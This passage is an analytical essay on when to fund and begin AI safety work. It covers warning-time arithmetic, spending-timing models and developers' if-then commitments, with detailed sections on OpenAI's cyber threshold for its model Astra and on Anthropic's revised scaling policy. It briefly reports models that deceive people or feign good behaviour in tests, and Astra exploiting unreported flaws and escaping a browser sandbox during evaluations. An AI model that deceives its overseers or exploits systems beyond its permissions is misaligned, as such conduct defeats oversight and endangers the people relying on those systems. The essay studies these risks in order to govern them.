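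Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much, and Dai asked why it could not complement later work on real systems. Dai also thought that because the job might take very long, researchers were justified in looking at other approaches now, to see whether any would be as safe without the philosophy. This is probably his most practical suggestion, because either result would be useful. If researchers found a safe method that did not depend on the philosophy, R would be much shorter than Dai feared. If they looked hard and found none, Hanson would have less reason to wait.

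Dai's second point was that funders also have less reason to wait, because waiting does not produce more researchers. He argued that once the signs are clear, safety research will have plenty of money but too few qualified researchers, so a dollar saved today will add little. Hanson replied that to discuss the question at all, they had to imagine having some influence over how something was allocated, whether they called it resources or talent. Dai accepted that people and money could go to other good causes today, and asked which use Hanson thought was better. A funder persuaded by Dai might spend the money on training researchers now, while one persuaded by Hanson would first ask what work there was for them to do.

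Dai's third point was that the signs justifying a start may already have appeared. How early to start depends on how hard the problems are, and people who think they are very hard will start on a weak sign. He mentioned Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thought foom was unlikely but that work on the problem was urgent. In an interview Dai quoted, Christiano gave a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35 percent chance within twenty.

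Hanson called these predictions "crazy extreme" and said he would happily bet against them. Automation had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and he thought only a huge jump in innovation, much like foom, could bring so large a change so soon. He therefore thought the case that worried Dai, in which AGI is fairly near but arrives without foom, was unlikely. Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades. He asked Hanson what probability would make substantial work worthwhile, but the thread contains no answer.

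Hanson's remark that people paid to work on a problem will always ask for more money applies less to these two critics. Dai said he had taken no money for his work beyond some small prizes, and that Christiano could have earned more elsewhere and was funding other researchers himself. Dai granted that both of them might be biased in other ways.

### Choices that have to be made early

*Thoughts on Robin Hanson’s AI Impacts interview* (2019), very probably by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that important decisions were already being made, because today's research helps to determine what kind of AGI people will eventually build, and some kinds may be much harder to control than others. If researchers can show that a line of work leads somewhere dangerous while it is still decades from success, the world has a fair chance of agreeing to try another, but it has almost no chance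 once working code is on a public website.

This changes how one should measure W. The response Byrnes has in mind is choosing a safer kind of AI, and it may be too late to do that many years before AGI arrives. The warning can then be too short even if AGI is distant and progress is smooth. Hanson disagrees. According to the summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he expects concrete signs of problems before it is too late, and doubts that people have to coordinate on big things ahead of time.

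Byrnes agrees with Hanson that there will be far more to do once people know what they are building. He objects only to the suggestion that there is little to do now, and lists questions that researchers could already study, such as how to make systems safe if they resemble the learning systems of 2019, and what exactly it would mean for an AI to have limited impact. He thinks progress towards AGI would not make these questions much easier. But Hanson doubted that the answers would be useful, and a list of open questions doesn't prove that they will be.

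He also describes how gradual progress could end badly. AI systems grow more powerful over ten or twenty years, and accidents get worse each year. People propose remedies after every accident, but these either fail or make the systems less useful. Some countries regulate, while others hope that a more capable AI will understand people better and so cause less trouble. Everyone can see the signs, but the accidents continue because nobody knows how to fix the cause. If AGI takes *N* years and the safety work takes *N* + 5, people who start today finish five years late, and each year of waiting adds another year unless later work goes faster.

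Hanson argued from citations that progress comes in small steps. Byrnes answers that mathematics has the same citation pattern as other fields, yet nobody knew how close a proof of the Poincaré conjecture was until Grigori Perelman announced one in 2002, after about a century of attempts. Readers can now trace the proof's steps back to work from the 1980s, but at the time nobody could say whether that work was on the right track. The example supports Yudkowsky's point about counting steps more than it supports any particular date for AGI.

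### What each argument needs

The argument from disputed signs holds only if D + A is greater than W − R. If the warning lasts ten years (W) and the work takes five (R), then recognising the sign (D) and deciding to act (A) must together take more than five years. Yudkowsky thinks they will, but with Grace's slower but working process, they might or might not. Even so, early research is only a partial remedy, because companies and governments that would ignore a warning may also ignore a finished safety method, especially a costly one. The argument therefore supports work on shortening A at least as strongly as it supports research.

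The argument from slow work holds only if R is greater than W even when D and A are zero and money is unlimited. Evidence from other fields can partly answer whether a large late effort could shorten R enough to fit within W. The early work must also be possible. If nobody can take the slow steps before seeing the actual systems, as Hanson believes, then R may be very long and starting now would not shorten it. In that case neither watchers nor early researchers would be enough, and people would have to lengthen W by developing the technology more slowly.

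## The case for dividing effort by kind of work and date of arrival

Hanson thinks most people should wait, while Dai and Yudkowsky think more of them should start now. Ord and Cotton-Barratt think the answer depends on the kind of work and on when the danger arrives. Some work loses most of its value if people do it too early, and other work does if they do it too late.

### Ord's order of work

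Ord's 2014 essay is about existential risks, threats that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He describes one effect that favours late work and four that favour early work.

Nearsightedness about future threats favours working on them later. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk was more serious, that she had picked the wrong part of the AI problem, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation was the better route. Ord doesn't blame her for failing to foresee this, but he faults her for leaving so much to luck when she could have achieved more by waiting until she knew more. Hanson's people of the year 1000 face an extreme form of the same problem.

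Course setting is better done early because an effort heading in the wrong direction wastes resources until somebody corrects it. Self-improvement, which Ord uses to mean a lasting gain in ability that takes little to keep up, is also better done early. A student gets more use from a degree at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation that can make itself less likely to collapse should do so soon.

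Growth means using labour now to get more labour later. For a while, recruiting can produce much faster growth than investing money does, and Ord thought an early hour of recruiting might bring in a hundred hours of work later. Growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined. Growing too fast can also change what a movement stands for or make it fall apart.

The fourth effect, serial depth, is a reason to start some research before the last few years, though the business examples Ord knew suggested a head start of at most a couple of years.

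He concluded that people should concentrate on course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade, and do more of the research on specific risks in the decades after that. He cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that growth or course setting could have ten times as much. If he was measuring both against the same later research, an hour of successful recruiting in 2014 was worth more than a hundred hours of research on a specific risk done that year. He didn't calculate these figures, so they are best read as guesses about the size of the effect.

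Nearsightedness is the smallest problem when gathering money, political influence and supporters, because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. So far Ord largely agrees with Hanson, who would also save resources for later. But Ord also wants to recruit people early, and Hanson thought it was too soon for that.

Ord makes an exception for some early research on specific risks. People may need it to find out whether a risk is credible or which parts of it deserve attention. It can also make a subject respectable enough for universities to take up, and it helps with fundraising, since a movement that stays abstract for years is hard to sustain. He counts this research as course setting or growth because it is valuable mainly for its effect on later work.

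The exception matters for a tracking effort because a watcher who can't tell a real danger from an imaginary one has little to report, and sometimes the only way to tell is to do research. For example, training a small AI model to see whether it learns to deceive its users is technical safety research, but the result may be most useful as a sign of whether the danger is real. Under Ord's scheme, this is among the safety research that people should do first.

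Ord's 2014 schedule set aside a decade for preparation, which ended in 2024. Someone who still accepts that schedule should expect much of the effort to have moved to direct research by now, even if they don't think AI has come faster than Ord expected.

### The value of one more unit of work

Ord's order makes most sense if the danger is decades away. But it may come sooner, and then only the people working now can do anything about it. Cotton-Barratt built two small models to see how much this should count, comparing work aimed at AGI arriving soon (S), which he took as by about 2035, with work aimed at AGI arriving later (L), in the fifty years after that.

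He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even roughly. It might take ten researcher-years or a hundred thousand. In that case, each tenfold increase in effort has about the same chance of being the one that solves it, so going from 10 researcher-years to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. If *x* is all the work that people will have done by the deadline, the chance of success is roughly

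**a + k ln x,**

where *a* and *k* are constants. The gain from one more unit is the slope of this curve, **k/x**. An extra year of work is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will get 100 researcher-years in all as on one that will get 1,000.

The value of a unit of work, *v*, is the probability *p* of facing the problem multiplied by the chance that the unit solves it. Cotton-Barratt also included a factor *n* for nearsightedness, which measures how relevant work done today will be. Writing *r* for the total resources, this gives *v* = *p* × *n* × *k*/*r*. If *k* is about the same for both problems, it cancels:

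**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).**

The last fraction is the other way up because a larger total makes each extra unit worth less.

For the numbers, he asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where he worked. By their median estimates, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case, and the late case would receive ten times the resources. The result is

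**0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.**

An extra unit of work aimed at early arrival was thus about three times as valuable as one aimed at late arrival, although early arrival was much less likely. With the other two medians unchanged, the extra unit is more valuable when aimed at early arrival if early arrival is more than one-fifteenth as likely as late arrival. Hanson, who expected AGI to take at least a century, might well have put the ratio below one-fifteenth.

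### Why the second model favours late work

In his first model, Cotton-Barratt assumed that work done today doesn't change how much work others do later. He doubted this, so in his second model he assumed instead that work attracts more work. In this model, the total amount of work on each problem grows exponentially, and anyone who raises it by 1 percent now makes it 1 percent higher at every later date.

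With logarithmic returns, a total that is 1 percent higher adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline comes in ten years or in fifty. The size of the future field therefore drops out of the calculation. What matters is how large a percentage one unit adds today, which depends on the work already done, *h*. One unit is 1 percent of a field with 100 units behind it, but only a tenth of a percent of a field with 1,000. The ratio becomes

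**v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66,**

since by the median estimate, people had already done three times as much work on the late problem. Late work now comes out about one and a half times as valuable.

The two answers differ by a factor of five, mostly because the models treat future workers differently. In the first model, a big field in 2060 makes today's contribution to the late problem nearly redundant, while in the second, today's contribution is part of the reason the field is big. The second model also leaves out nearsightedness. Multiplying by 1.5 again to include it gives 0.99, almost exactly even, but the factor may not belong there, because newcomers can work on whatever seems relevant by then.

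Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. The estimates also varied a great deal:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of arrival, soon to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, later to soon | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

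The first model's result ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimate in every row, to 153, using the highest. The second model's ranges from 0.17 to 17. Probably no single researcher held all the highest or all the lowest views, but Cotton-Barratt admitted that one colleague's estimates might clearly favour early work and another's might clearly favour late work. He concluded only that neither kind is worth hundreds of times more than the other, and that people were perhaps neglecting the early case.

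People who are unsure about the resources also need to average 1/*r* rather than *r*, because the value depends on 1/*r*. Suppose the late problem is equally likely to get five or fifty times the resources of the early one. The average multiple is 27.5, but the average of 1/5 and 1/50 is 0.11, which corresponds to a multiple of about nine. The possibility that few people will ever work on the late problem raises the value of working on it today.

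He had another reason to suspect that researchers neglect early arrival. Suppose they reasonably give it a 1 percent chance. If it doesn't happen, they will usually think later that the chance was even lower, and few people want to risk looking foolish after spending twenty years preparing for it. But he also saw that a large effort built around early arrival might discredit the whole subject if nothing happened on time.

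All these estimates date from 2015, and more than half of the 20-year "soon" window has now passed. The formulas still work, but anyone using them today needs new numbers, especially for the likelihood of early arrival.

### Models of how fast to spend

Cotton-Barratt compared two uses for one extra unit of work. Later models cover how a funder should spread a whole budget over the years. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, Michael Dickens imagines donors who hold a fixed sum, decide once a decade how much to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. If they have paid for enough research when AGI arrives, they can use the leftover money for other good things. If they haven't, everyone dies. They aim to do as much good as possible with the leftover money.

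The model takes six inputs: the starting sum, the return on investments, median estimates of the date of AGI and of the research required, and the uncertainty in each estimate. According to the model, donors should spend at most about 3 percent of the money a year if the median date is around 2050. If the median is a century away, they should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year for the first decade, and less after that if AGI still hasn't arrived.

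A larger model comes from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, try to maximise the probability that AGI goes well, which they write as

**U = ∫ p(t) Q(t) e^(−dt) dt.**

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if it arrives then. The last factor allows for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, with *d* set at 2 percent a year. *Q* depends on how much research the funder has paid for and how much influence the funder has over AI developers. *Q* follows an S-shaped curve, so a little preparation achieves almost nothing, more achieves a lot, and then the gains tail off. The user can set about 40 numbers, including the expected arrival date, the difficulty of safety, the growth of the funds and how quickly returns diminish.

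The table shows roughly what share of the funds they would spend each year up to 2030. For the hard cases, their text gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

They put actual spending at no more than 3 percent. The bottom row changes most because of the S-shaped curve. If safety is hard and AGI is near, a funder has to spend quickly to get past the flat part of the curve. If AGI is far off, the funder does better to let the money grow until it can pay for enough preparation to make a difference. Following the best schedule instead of spending a steady 4 percent yields a gain of 39 percent when AGI is expected in 2030 and safety is of medium difficulty, but under 2 percent when AGI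 is expected in 2050 and safety is hard.

Dickens recommends spending 5 percent a year if the median forecast for AGI is about ten years away, while Cook and Corlouer recommend 25 to 35 percent if it is eight years away. Much of the gap probably arises because Dickens's model includes the value of money left after AGI and Cook and Corlouer's doesn't. An earlier version of Dickens's model also left this out, and its recommended spending was far higher, in some conditions everything at once. A funder would therefore have to decide what money will be good for after AGI before using either schedule.

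Both models also depend on assumptions that are easy to doubt. In Dickens's model, money turns into research instantly. Cook and Corlouer think the greatest weakness of their model is how it treats research that other people would do anyway. Their starting sum, about $4 billion for AI safety, came from an estimate of the wealth of donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after they published, which shows that saved money can disappear before anyone needs it.

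In the comments on his essay, Dickens applied the model to labour instead of money. He assumed that the field had 1 percent of the workers it needed, that recruiting and training increased their number by 20 percent a year, and that the median date for AGI was 2050. The best plan in the model was to spend all effort on recruiting and training until 2050 and start direct research only after that. This takes Ord's order to an extreme. If AGI came before its median date, nobody would have done any safety research. This plan presumably came out best because so small a field would almost certainly fail anyway. The early research that Ord makes an exception for would at least help people find out whether they were recruiting for the right problem.

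### What a warning is worth to a funder

The spending models also suggest a way to value a tracking effort. Suppose a funder thinks safety is of medium difficulty and expects AGI around 2050. By Cook and Corlouer's table, this funder should spend 10 percent a year. If watchers then report signs that move the expected date to 2030, the rate should rise to 30 percent. Without that report, the funder would keep saving money that would probably come too late. A report that moved the date from 2030 to 2050 would be just as useful, because it would stop the funder from spending too fast.

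Cook and Corlouer also looked at an AGI "fire alarm", after which the funder knows the exact date of arrival and can spend part of the remaining money at once. With six months' warning and 10 percent of that money to spend, their measure of success was 36 percent higher than with no alarm. With a year's warning and 20 percent, it was 56 percent higher. They hadn't expected that the alarm would also make it better to spend more beforehand.

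These two figures aren't reliable. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, found that the relative value of spending before and after the alarm depended on whether one counted in dollars or millions of dollars, which can't be right. Cook accepted that this part of the model was faulty and later wrote that he hadn't recomputed the results. The main table assumes no spending after an alarm, so this error doesn't affect it. But Cook added that the rates in the table are probably too high if there will be many good ways to spend money after an alarm.

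### When other people are spending too

Trammell had a more basic objection. The model finds the best schedule for one funder who controls all the money for AI safety. A funder who controls only part of it has to allow for what the other funders will do.

Suppose the field has $100 million, and one funder with $10 million of it thinks that $60 million should go to early work and $40 million to late work. If she expects the other funders to spend $70 million of their $90 million on early work, she should put all her own money into late work. The best split for the whole field can therefore be the wrong split for a single funder.

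Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, analyzed such a game between two funders who care about the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the impatient one pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later. The impatient funder has the advantage of moving first, because she can spend quickly knowing that the other will cover the later years, and he can stop her only by leaving those years unfunded. If the law forces a small patient funder among impatient ones to pay out a minimum each year, he loses almost as much as if it took all his money.

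The paper isn't about AI, and its funders differ in patience, not in their beliefs about dates. But someone who expects AGI in 2030 will act much like an impatient funder, and someone who expects it in 2060 will act much like a patient one, so the same division of labour may appear. Cook granted that Trammell had a fair point, but thought treating the funders as a single funder was still accurate enough, because people who fund work on AI risk share a goal.

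This may be less true now that more money is arriving from new donors. According to the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, the AI boom could produce $50 billion to $100 billion a year in philanthropy across all causes over the next few years. Even a small share of that would be large compared with the budgets in these models.

People already disagree about when to spend some of that money. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research group on the transition to advanced AI, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for saving most of it until AI systems are rapidly improving AI. They think a philanthropist who takes this prospect seriously should expect investments to grow perhaps 10 to 100 times. They also argue that AGI isn't a hard deadline for spending, whereas both spending models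 count money for safety only if donors spend it before AGI arrives. MacAskill thinks donors will by then be able to pay AI systems to do the work.

Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, reports MacAskill's estimate, from a draft, that a large donor might want to give away 5 percent of its budget before the end of 2029. She and her colleagues at Manifund, a funding platform, put the figure at 30 to 50 percent. Spread over the remaining three years and five months, MacAskill's estimate comes to about 1.5 percent a year and Manifund's to 9 to 15 percent.

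Her first argument is that philanthropic funding will grow faster than investments in AI, partly because future donors already hold such investments. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, if a donor's savings and everyone's spending on the problem both grow tenfold, each dollar does a tenth as much good, so the donor gains nothing by waiting. Saving helps only if the donor's money grows faster than total spending on the problem. Manifund also argues that giving now creates more things to fund in one to five years, which is Ord's growth effect, and that people should spend while humans still have some power over events.

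Both sides are guessing about growth rates that nobody has observed, so neither percentage deserves much confidence. But Carol N has good reason to think that a donor's timing should depend on what other donors will do. Likewise, someone deciding whether to pay for one more watcher needs to know how many watchers other donors already support.

### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord returned to the subject in March 2026 with *Broad Timelines*, which is about transformative AI. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but he gives an 80 percent chance that it will arrive in 3 to 100 years. In an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he kept the median and added that he couldn't rule out arrival within nine months.

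He thinks other people should have similarly wide ranges, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are unsure themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, is known for expecting AGI very soon. His median estimate is 2030 for AI that matches top experts at almost every mental task, but he sees a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2050.

Ord warns against using this uncertainty as a reason to wait. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will settle the date until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be left. If he is right, people can't rely on a tracking effort to learn when to start. Tracking could still be useful, because forecasts may change a lot even while the date remains unsettled. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, went from about 50 years away to about 5 within five years.

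Ord strongly recommends that governments, universities and civil society prepare more for early arrival. He is less sure that people already working on AI risk should do so, since they may already be relying too heavily on it. Longer projects can still be worthwhile. Ord had thought it was too late to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he gives transformative AI only a 1 in 5 chance of coming within five years, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. An option twice as good as the next best would easily remain the best after losing 20 percent of its value. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, he guesses that it remains the best about half the time after accounting for when transformative AI might arrive.

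Ord's dates change Cotton-Barratt's results considerably. If the two windows are restarted from 2026, "soon" ends in 2046 and "later" in 2096. Ord gives at least a 50 percent chance to the first window and at most 40 percent to the second, so the ratio of likelihoods is at least 1.25 instead of 0.22. If the other 2015 medians still held, the first model would give about 19 and the second about 3.8, and both would now favour work aimed at early arrival. They probably don't all hold, because people have done a lot of work on near-term systems since 2015, which lowers the value of adding more. Ord also means something slightly different by transformative AI than Cotton-Barratt meant by AGI. But in the second model, late work would come out ahead again only if past work on the late problem were less than 0.8 times past work on the early one, instead of three times.

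A reader replying to Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that most people should concentrate on short timelines. The reader gave a 50 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and thought that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late dates is less useful if AI comes early. This claim about usefulness is reasonable for research on controlling current systems, but less so for work that depends on who runs today's AI companies or governments, because those people may all have been replaced by 2040.

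Another reader doubted that the field was hedging well even against early arrival. Research may not finish in time if AGI is near, so this reader wanted more of the effort to go into slowing AI development. In the condition for tracking to be enough, that means lengthening W because there is no time to shorten R.

### Which date offers the most influence

The case for preparing for a particular date depends only partly on how likely that date is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good people could do if they knew that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

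For work to prevent AI from taking over, it multiplies how much people can reduce the risk by how good the future would be if they succeeded. Cotton-Barratt's models don't include the second factor. Two Forethought researchers estimated it separately, and both gave the highest value to a future in which AI research is automated in 2035. If that happens by 2027, they fear that a few people could seize power before institutions can react. If it takes until 2045, they think authoritarian governments, especially China's, are likely to control more of what happens.

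The future after a prevented takeover was worth 29 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case by one researcher's figures, and 54 percent more by the other's. Someone choosing between two equally likely dates should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by at least 29 or 54 percent more in that case, depending on whose figures they use.

Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once may well meet this condition, because skilled people would be scarcer than money in the 2027 case. Funders may not meet it, since nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars that quickly, and Forethought recommends that they aim nearer to 2035. For work on making the future better once takeover has been avoided, it tentatively favours the latest date, because the world is more likely to survive to benefit from that work if arrival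 is late.

The researchers call some of their own numbers "illegible guesses" and say they might have reached a different order on another day. One of them rated every outcome three to five times as high as the other did. Even if the figures are right, a difference of 29 or 54 percent is small compared with the disagreement over how likely early arrival is. The highest of Cotton-Barratt's eight estimates of that likelihood was ten times the lowest. Better evidence about dates would probably change a funder's plans more than a better estimate of how much each possible future is worth.

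## The case for agreeing the response before the signs appear

Some writers on AI risk want companies and governments to commit to a response before any sign appears, mainly to shorten the decision delay, A. The if-then commitments they propose need four parts: a sign, a test that can detect it, an action, and someone to check that the developer has run the test properly and taken the action.

### One example, from sign to action

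Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper examines the danger that an AI model might advise an amateur on making a chemical or biological weapon as well as a human expert could. Few people have that expertise, and very few of them would want to misuse it. A capable enough model would give anyone the same advice.

Karnofsky calls the sign a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep knowledge of the subject. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe.

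The most direct test would be to give such people the model and some basic equipment, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this test, because any participant who succeeded would have released a weapon. Researchers could use a harmless substitute that is about as difficult to make, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the AI and answer participants' questions in a chat. This would show where people most need help, and researchers could later put the same questions to a real model. The cheapest test is a quiz on chemistry and biology. Answering a quiz is much easier than guiding someone through the whole job, so a poor score is some evidence that the model is safe, but a good score doesn't show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that developers act when tests show a model is near the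 tripwire, before there is proof that it has crossed it.

The action is to offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and to store it so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that can't do both should not release or even keep such a model, so it would probably have to pause development as the tripwire gets close.

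When Karnofsky wrote, the weakest part was checking that companies kept their commitments. Companies planned to inform their boards and commission outside audits, but few outsiders could enforce anything. He thought the commitments would eventually need qualified auditors and the force of law, and that regulators might have enough practical experience to draw on by about 2026.

A commitment like this can also shorten the response time, R. A company that expects its models to reach the tripwire in three years knows what protections it needs by then and can start hiring. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, saying that several of its teams had to expand greatly to have a reasonable chance of being ready. He thinks the method works best against a few large catastrophes that people can prevent, and less well against harm that builds up through many small incidents.

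### Lists of signs with no action attached

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni had already named some signs in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds miners took underground to warn of gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints his article with a critic's objections after each point.

Etzioni's canaries were AI that sets up its own learning problems, cars that drive themselves as well as people do, AI that can do most of a doctor's job, and AI that shows real understanding in a short conversation. As an example of the last, he told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, but Alexa couldn't answer. He excluded victories at games such as Go because he thought human engineers had done most of the work. He also excluded the full Turing test, in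 which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because a machine that passed would already have reached human level. Once any of these signs appeared, he expected "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

His critic agreed that most of these would be signs of AGI, but objected that they might come too late. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job would probably be close to AGI, and preparing for AGI might take many years. If these are the first signs anyone looks for, W is short. The critic compared Etzioni to someone who refuses to fund disease control until a local outbreak is spreading quickly.

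Two readers commented on Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles behind Etzioni's trophy question. One pointed out that before Etzioni published his list, the 2019 language model GPT-2 had already raised the best score from 63 to 71 percent, more than a quarter of the way to the human score of about 92. The other thought a test with such a rigid format was open to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people aim at it. Developers can train a system to solve the puzzles without giving it much general understanding.

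Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a more systematic way to choose signs in *Artificial Canaries* (2021). Experts draw a diagram of which advances in AI depend on which others, and the best canaries, or warning signs, are the advances that many later ones depend on. This should help with Etzioni's problem of late signs, since it directs attention to early steps. The diagram also shows where the experts disagree, but it can't include an advance that none of them has thought of.

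Neither proposal commits anyone to do anything. Chatbots now answer the trophy question easily, and no company or government had promised to act when they began to. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or feigned good behaviour. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, all the conditions in such a promise, and that companies should act as if they had made it. Few companies will feel bound by a promise they never made. Deception in a laboratory test may also have been a poor choice of sign, since a weak model can deceive someone without being able to do much harm. But the exercise shows how easily people can get used to a sign when they haven't decided beforehand how to respond to it.

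### OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, does specify actions to take when its warning signs appear. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI capabilities that could cause "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two thresholds for each kind of capability. The thresholds for cyberattacks are roughly as follows.

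| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important security flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before releasing it, and guard against its own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company |
| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

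A group of OpenAI's leaders recommends what to do when a model crosses a threshold. The company's top management can accept or reject the advice without agreement from anyone outside the company, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI first had to apply the Critical threshold in the summer of 2026. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it.

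Astra scored perfectly on a set of tasks that involved turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In further tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

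OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It then judged them good enough for release, but at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 percent would still have to get past separate filters and monitoring.

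This is fairly good evidence that a threshold can shorten A. OpenAI went from its first doubts to a firm finding in less than four weeks, and it tightened its controls before the finding was firm. OpenAI also credits the framework with guiding its preparations in June 2025, when its models approached the High threshold for biology.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its own rule to the letter. The rule was to halt development until the company had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. During August, OpenAI held back its larger training runs but continued smaller ones under stricter controls, and it judged for itself whether the new safeguards were enough. At the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was revising the framework that contained the rule because its models were approaching or reaching the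 framework's critical thresholds.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's commitment was older and in some ways stricter. It dates from September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described it as a public promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The policy grouped the safeguards into levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level in place in time.

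Version 3.0 dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were much vaguer in practice than the company had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
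- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competition and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the protection that the higher levels called for. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

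In the policy itself, Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

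Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes nonbinding safety goals and grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in some cases outside experts must review the report.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; v3.4, 8 July 2026) still includes some promises to delay, but only for "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is under control, or until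 it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have their own risks under control, it will wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

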